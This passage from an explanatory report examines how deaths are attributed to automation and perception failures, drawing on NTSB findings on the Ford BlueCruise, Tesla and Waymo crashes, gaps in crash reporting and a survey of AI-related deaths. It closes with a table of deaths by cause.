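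The conflict also runs the other way. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, show that making error rates equal can make a model easier to attack. Their simplest case has two groups of equal size whose measurements follow bell curves. Group A is centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and group B on +1 with a larger standard deviation K. The model assigns everything above a cut-off to group B. The cut-off that gives both groups the same error rate is:

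−1 + 2 / (K + 1)

With K = 2, this is −0.33, while the cut-off with the fewest errors overall is 0.24. Their formulas give the following error rates when an attacker can shift each measurement by 0.3:

| Cut-off | Attack | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewest errors (0.24) | No | 10.8% | 35.2% | 23.0% |
| Fewest errors (0.24) | Yes | 17.4% | 40.9% | 29.1% |
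| Equal errors (−0.33) | No | 25.2% | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| Equal errors (−0.33) | Yes | 35.7% | 30.3% | 33.0% |

The attack adds 6.2 percentage points to the average error with the first cut-off and 7.7 with the fairer one. Equalising the errors moves the cut-off towards the centre of group A, where measurements are closer together, so the attacker can push more of them across it. Group B's error under attack is still lower with the fairer cut-off, at 30.3% instead of 40.9%, so only group A is worse off.

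Tran and colleagues also found the effect in neural networks trained on images, and proposed a training method that they say balances accuracy, fairness and robustness well. Nanda and colleagues reduced the difference in robustness between groups by penalising it during training. Developers who equalise miss rates for adults and children should therefore repeat their attack tests for each group afterwards. *GF-Score* describes a way to estimate a finished model's robustness for each class without retraining the model or running attacks.

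## Which cause do investigators name, and how many deaths can be put down to each?

When several failures combine in one crash, investigators often attribute it to the person who should have been watching. Neither Ford braked before the BlueCruise crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia, but the NTSB named the driver first in both findings.

### The official causes of the Ford crashes

The NTSB ends an investigation with a probable cause, its formal finding about why the accident happened, and usually adds contributing factors. For the San Antonio crash, it named "the driver's failure to respond to the stationary vehicle ahead due to distraction", and traced the distraction to the navigation screen and the driver's overreliance on the automation. Contributing factors included the system's inability to detect and respond to the stopped Honda, and the Honda's position in the centre lane, which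 may have resulted from its driver's drinking.

The NTSB attributed the Philadelphia crash to the driver's impairment by alcohol, which cannabis may have worsened, and her probable phone use. It blamed this distraction on "overreliance on and misuse of the vehicle's hands-free partial automation system". The contributing factors were her speed, about 27 mph over the limit, and Ford's poor integration of its speed-limiting feature with BlueCruise.

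The Philadelphia finding omits the detector's failure, even though it appears in the perception log. Anyone counting deaths from these findings alone would therefore record a perception failure in San Antonio, where the perception log was empty, but not in Philadelphia. The driver's speed may explain the difference, because the NTSB thought the system would have done better at 45 mph.

In the Tempe crash, too, the NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak safety management among the contributing factors, but not the software's inconsistent classification of Elaine Herzberg.

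### An alarm that a glance could reset

A camera on the Ford's steering column tracks where the driver is looking, and the car warns the driver after 5 continuous seconds of looking away. A forward glance of 0.2 seconds restarts the count, so a driver could look away for 4.8 of every 5 seconds without triggering a warning. At the San Antonio car's speed, a car travels about 160 metres in 4.8 seconds.

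The San Antonio driver's last three looks at the screen lasted 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each one, he looked at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds respectively. The system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. It had warned him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, and the NTSB calculates that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away.

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates cars for safety, has a stricter test. To earn its top rating, a car must also detect when a driver's glances away from the road add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period, and only a 2-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver exceeded that limit, but another warning might not have prevented the crash, since he went back to the screen after the first two warnings.

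In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver looking towards the windscreen for the last 5 seconds before the crash. An image from 2 seconds before impact shows a rectangular object in her hand at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put a volunteer in an identical car and had him look at a phone held in that position. The system consistently recorded that he was looking at the road, because its camera couldn't see anything between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

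### Why people supervise automation poorly

People miss things they rarely see. The NTSB cites laboratory experiments in which participants watched very short clips of road scenes. Participants could recognise a hazard in less than half a second when half of the clips contained one, but they missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% did. A driver on a quiet motorway at night has even less reason to expect a stopped car.

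Looking away also slows the driver's response after they look back. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens that the NTSB cites, drivers took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard after glances of more than 1.6 seconds inside the car. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds and had no collisions. At 75 mph (121 km/h), a car travels about 17 metres in the extra half second. The participants were steering and braking themselves, so drivers who have handed both tasks to a machine may do worse.

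Automation also gives drivers time to do other things. Studies of everyday driving have found that people handle phones and screens more, and look away from the road for longer, when a Level 2 system is on. Some drivers do this deliberately, such as the man who was playing a game on his phone while his Tesla steered before he died in a crash in Mountain View, California, in 2018. Others let their minds wander because nothing holds their attention.

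Improving a system can therefore make its driver worse at supervising it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a system misses 1 in 1,000 stopped cars and its driver catches 98% of those misses. An improved version misses only 1 in 10,000, but its driver has grown used to doing nothing and catches only 80%. In both cases, the vehicle hits 2 of every 100,000 stopped cars.

Real crash rates are compatible with this effect. The NTSB cites a 2024 IIHS study of Nissan and BMW cars, which found that adding Level 2 automation did not lower crash rates compared with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features. The IIHS concluded that Level 2 systems are mainly a convenience.

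### One decisive failure or many

The traditional way to find a root cause is to look for the failure without which no one would have been harmed. Investigators can test the answer against evidence, a court can assign responsibility, and an engineer knows what to repair. The method works well for a single broken part, such as the miscalibrated sensor on Lion Air 610.

In Philadelphia, several failures meet that test. An attentive driver would have had about 5 seconds to see the stopped car. Earlier detection could have triggered the brakes, and a speed limiter set to 45 mph would have given both the driver and the software more time. A police officer will naturally name the driver's inattention as the cause, while an engineer at Ford can do more about the late detection and the lack of a speed limiter.

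James Reason, a British psychologist, rejected the search for a single cause. He compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, and argued that an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are errors made on the spot, and others are decisions that people made long before. In Philadelphia the slices look like this:

| Barrier | What went wrong |
| --- | --- |
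| Driver | She had been drinking and was probably using her phone |
| Driver monitoring | It could not tell a phone on the steering wheel from the road |
| Speed control | It allowed 72 mph in a 45 mph zone |
| Work-zone limits on BlueCruise | A lower speed limit alone did not switch off hands-free driving |
| Collision warning and automatic braking | The software had no confident detection before impact |
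| Federal rules | No US standard covered driver monitoring or automatic braking when Ford built the car |

According to the NTSB, both drivers stopped watching partly because they trusted the automation, so one barrier weakened another. The image of holes lining up obscures this link because it suggests that each barrier failed independently, through bad luck.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a model of accidents that treats safety as a problem of control. A regulator has to keep carmakers within safe limits, a carmaker has to do the same for its cars and their drivers, and each needs accurate feedback. In this model, an accident can happen because control fails, even if no component breaks.

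Feedback was poor at every level in the Ford crashes. The monitoring system classed a distracted driver as attentive. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from the driver's post on an online forum on 8 March 2024, five days after the Philadelphia crash. It learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month late, from the NTSB. NHTSA depends on carmakers for such reports, so it could not have known sooner.

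Leveson's approach also has a weakness, because it gives investigators no obvious point at which to stop looking for causes. They can trace almost any crash back to a missing regulation, but it is hard to prove that the regulation would have saved anyone. Spreading the blame widely can also hide plain misconduct. For example, Ford's design did not make the Philadelphia driver drink, and most owners of the same car have not killed anyone.

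The broader view is more useful for preventing the next crash. The NTSB's practice supports this, because it named the drivers' failures as the probable causes but sent all six of its new recommendations to Ford and federal agencies. Neither view gives a single count of deaths by cause, since the two men killed in Philadelphia could be counted under drink-driving, speeding or failed detection.

### The crash in Katy, Texas

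On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and crashed into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas* (Transport Topics, 2026) reports that the driver told the authorities he had been using driver-assistance automation, and that the sheriff's office repeated this in a statement. Tesla's software came under suspicion. On 22 June, the company's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

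Recovered vehicle data support that explanation, though Tesla had an obvious interest in it. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report from 15 July, found that the driver engaged Full Self-Driving (FSD) and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car crashed at more than 70 mph. The speed limit was 30 mph, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*.

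Some coverage then overcorrected, such as The Next Web's summary, which says the NTSB found that the driver, not FSD, caused the crash. The NTSB has not yet named a cause, and it describes its information as preliminary and subject to change. An Associated Press report published by Fortune (2026) more cautiously said that the finding suggested the software was not to blame.

It is still unknown why the driver pressed the pedal. According to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026), he said he had switched on FSD while changing the music and then "passed out". Authorities found no alcohol in his system. If he was unconscious with his foot on the accelerator, neither a perception error nor a deliberate act caused the crash. Someone looking for failed safeguards would also ask whether the car detected his condition, and why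 it could travel at more than twice the speed limit on a residential street.

Avila's family sued Tesla and the driver on 24 June, claiming in part that the technology failed to detect the end of the road. According to Covering Katy, prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July, two weeks before the NTSB's preliminary report. The agency's final report is due between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and it appears to have published no further findings by early December 2026.

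In a similar, earlier crash, a Tesla Model S hit a tree near Spring, Texas, in April 2021, killing two men. Police said nobody had been in the driver's seat. In its preliminary report, the NTSB (2021) warned readers not to draw conclusions about the cause. It later found that someone had pressed the accelerator as far as 98.8%, according to Teslarati. In its final report in 2023, the NTSB blamed the driver's speed and alcohol impairment.

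### Crash reports and their gaps

Most US data on such crashes come from a standing order that NHTSA issued in 2021. A carmaker must report a crash if a Level 2 system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, and if the crash involved any of the following:

- a death, or someone taken to hospital
- a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag deployment or a vehicle that had to be towed

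The 30-second window means carmakers must also report crashes where the automation switched off just before impact. But a car at 70 mph travels more than 900 metres in 30 seconds, and the driver may have taken over in that time. A report under the order therefore doesn't show that the automation was driving at impact, let alone that it made an error.

Two recent deaths show how little readers can learn from a crash entry. On 22 August 2026, a Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and hit an oncoming car, killing its driver. Tesla listed its system as "Verified Engaged" but withheld the crash description and software version as confidential, according to UA.News' *Tesla confirms driver-assistance system was active 30 seconds before fatal crash* (2026). In May, a 23-year-old Tesla driver died after leaving the road in Clute, Texas. That entry also lists the system as "Verified Engaged"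 and gives a speed of 104 mph, but police suspected a medical episode, according to Pplware's Portuguese report *Tesla confirma* (2026).

The totals are also misleading because they make a manufacturer that monitors its cars closely look worse than one that doesn't. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of all those filed for Level 2 systems. No other carmaker reported more than 99, and nine reported fewer than 10. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, while Ford's system doesn't transmit whether an airbag has deployed. More than half of new 2023 cars from nine other major manufacturers could steer and control their speed at the same time, so those companies probably had many crashes that they never heard about.

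The NTSB wants cars to notify their makers of reportable crashes automatically and to record what the automation was doing. The European Union already requires new cars to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. NHTSA planned to propose more recording requirements for partial automation but dropped the plan in 2025.

NHTSA also sends its own teams to investigate selected crashes. Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home* reports nearly 50 such investigations of Teslas since 2016, involving about two dozen deaths. The agency selected those crashes because it suspected driver assistance was in use, so automation did not necessarily cause those deaths.

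At least one more person has died since September. On 22 October 2026, a Tesla killed a 71-year-old man who was crossing Interstate 80 on foot in Vallejo, California, at about 2:35 a.m. The driver told police that FSD was on, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* (2026). The car's video shows it braking and swerving left. A second vehicle appears to have hit the man afterwards. The published account doesn't establish whether the driver or the software braked, or when the software first detected the man, so it is too early to put this death down to a perception failure.

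### A survey of deaths involving AI

The broadest attempt to collect such cases covers much more than cars. Tuovinen, in *Death by AI*, searched three public databases of AI incidents for words such as "fatal" and "kill" and sorted the results into five categories:

- robots, including vehicles and weapons
- essential services, such as policing and health care
- hazardous guidance, such as dangerous navigation directions
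- algorithmic recommendations on social media and shopping sites
- conversational agents, or chatbots

Robots were by far the largest category, with more than 50 incidents. Well over 30 of these were fatal accidents with autonomous vehicles, mostly Teslas, but in many it is unclear whether Autopilot was on. Many of the other robots used no AI. Industrial robots, for example, usually follow fixed programs, and surgeons control surgical robots remotely.

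About 15 incidents involved military uses, and in almost all of them a person had decided to attack. Tuovinen lists Kargu-2 drones in Libya and KUB-BLA drones in Ukraine as possible exceptions.

The survey can't show how many deaths resulted from each cause. Tuovinen sorted incidents by type of system, not by what went wrong, and did all the sorting alone. He calls the findings tentative. The databases also depend largely on news coverage, which can preserve a mistaken first report like the one from Katy.

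### Fatal crashes involving Waymo's robotaxis

Robotaxis are a simpler case in one respect, because no driver in the car shares responsibility for watching the road. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars had been involved in three fatal crashes by October 2026, and that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) reports that a human driver in San Francisco hit an empty Waymo from behind in standing traffic, and that a motorcyclist in Arizona ran into the back of one that was slowing to turn into a car park.

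The third crash happened in Dallas late on 7 August 2026. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) gives the police account in its headline. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) adds details from Waymo and the police. The robotaxi was travelling at 24 mph when it detected a man about 150 feet (46 metres) ahead, on the far side of the road, and began to slow. An SUV then hit him at about 35 mph and threw him about 30 feet into the robotaxi's lane. He struck the left rear side of the robotaxi, which had slowed to about 5 mph, and later died in hospital.

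If those figures are right, the car's perception worked well. It had more than 4 seconds before it would have reached him, and at 24 mph it could have stopped in well under 50 feet. Police said nobody was at fault.

However, fault and cause are different questions. In San Francisco in 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a Waymo competitor. Cruise was not at fault for that first collision, but its car then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

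Rules about fault can also hide errors by the automation. In Denver in August 2026, a driver hit a car that had stopped behind a Waymo and pushed it into the robotaxi. Both drivers claimed the Waymo had stopped for no apparent reason, while Waymo said its vehicle was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the driver at the back for following too closely, which he may have done whichever account is true. If a robotaxi braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, the official record could still list the driver behind it as at fault.

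There seem to have been no further deaths in Waymo crashes by early December. In Phoenix on 16 November, a car hit one of two stopped Waymos and pushed it into the other, and someone suffered life-threatening injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* (2026). Local television reported that the injured person was the driver of the car that hit the Waymo.

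Robotaxi data also have gaps. Companies must report even very minor collisions, and the IIHS judged that only 22% of 736 reported crashes were serious enough that an ordinary driver would have told the police. Companies do not have to publish how far their cars drive, so the IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which releases its mileage voluntarily (ConsumerAffairs, *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*).

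### Deaths by cause

The table lists some of the accidents in which an official inquiry found that a sensor or perception failure played a part.

| Cause | Accident | Deaths | Official finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor malfunction | Lion Air 610 (2018) | 189 | A miscalibrated sensor activated MCAS, whose design was also inadequate |
| Sensor malfunction | Ethiopian 302 (2019) | 157 | MCAS pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading |
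| Sensor malfunction | XL Airways 888T (2008) | 7 | Frozen sensors disabled the stall protection, which the crew tested too low |
| Sensor malfunction | Tornado over Kuwait (2003) | 2 | A silent identification system was one of several contributory factors |
| Functional insufficiency | Williston (2016) | 1 | The automation could not identify a crossing truck; the probable cause names both drivers |
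| Functional insufficiency | Tempe (2018) | 1 | The software did not account for jaywalkers; the probable cause names the operator |
| Functional insufficiency | San Antonio (2024) | 1 | The system's failure to detect a stopped car contributed |
| Functional insufficiency | Philadelphia (2024) | 2 | Conditions were probably beyond the system's capabilities; the probable cause names the driver |
| Bias against a group of people | None known | 0 | |
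| Adversarial attack on a model | None known | 0 | |

This gives 355 deaths for sensor malfunction and 5 for functional insufficiency. Each cause has four accidents in the table, so the difference partly reflects the size of airliners. The totals also depend heavily on how the accidents are classified. MCAS also had a design flaw, and so did the Patriot system that shot down the Tornado. If the two MCAS crashes and the Tornado shootdown count under both causes, functional insufficiency accounts for 353 deaths.

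The four car crashes also fit the statistical sense of algorithmic bias to varying degrees, though none of the official findings uses that term. The count of zero deaths from bias against a group excludes deaths to which biased pulse oximeters have probably contributed, because nobody can identify the individual patients.

The table has no row for sensor degradation because NHTSA has not finished its investigation of Teslas in glare, fog and dust, which covers one death. The table also excludes the seven deaths that Abbott reported in connection with its faulty glucose sensors, because no authority has established that the fault caused them.
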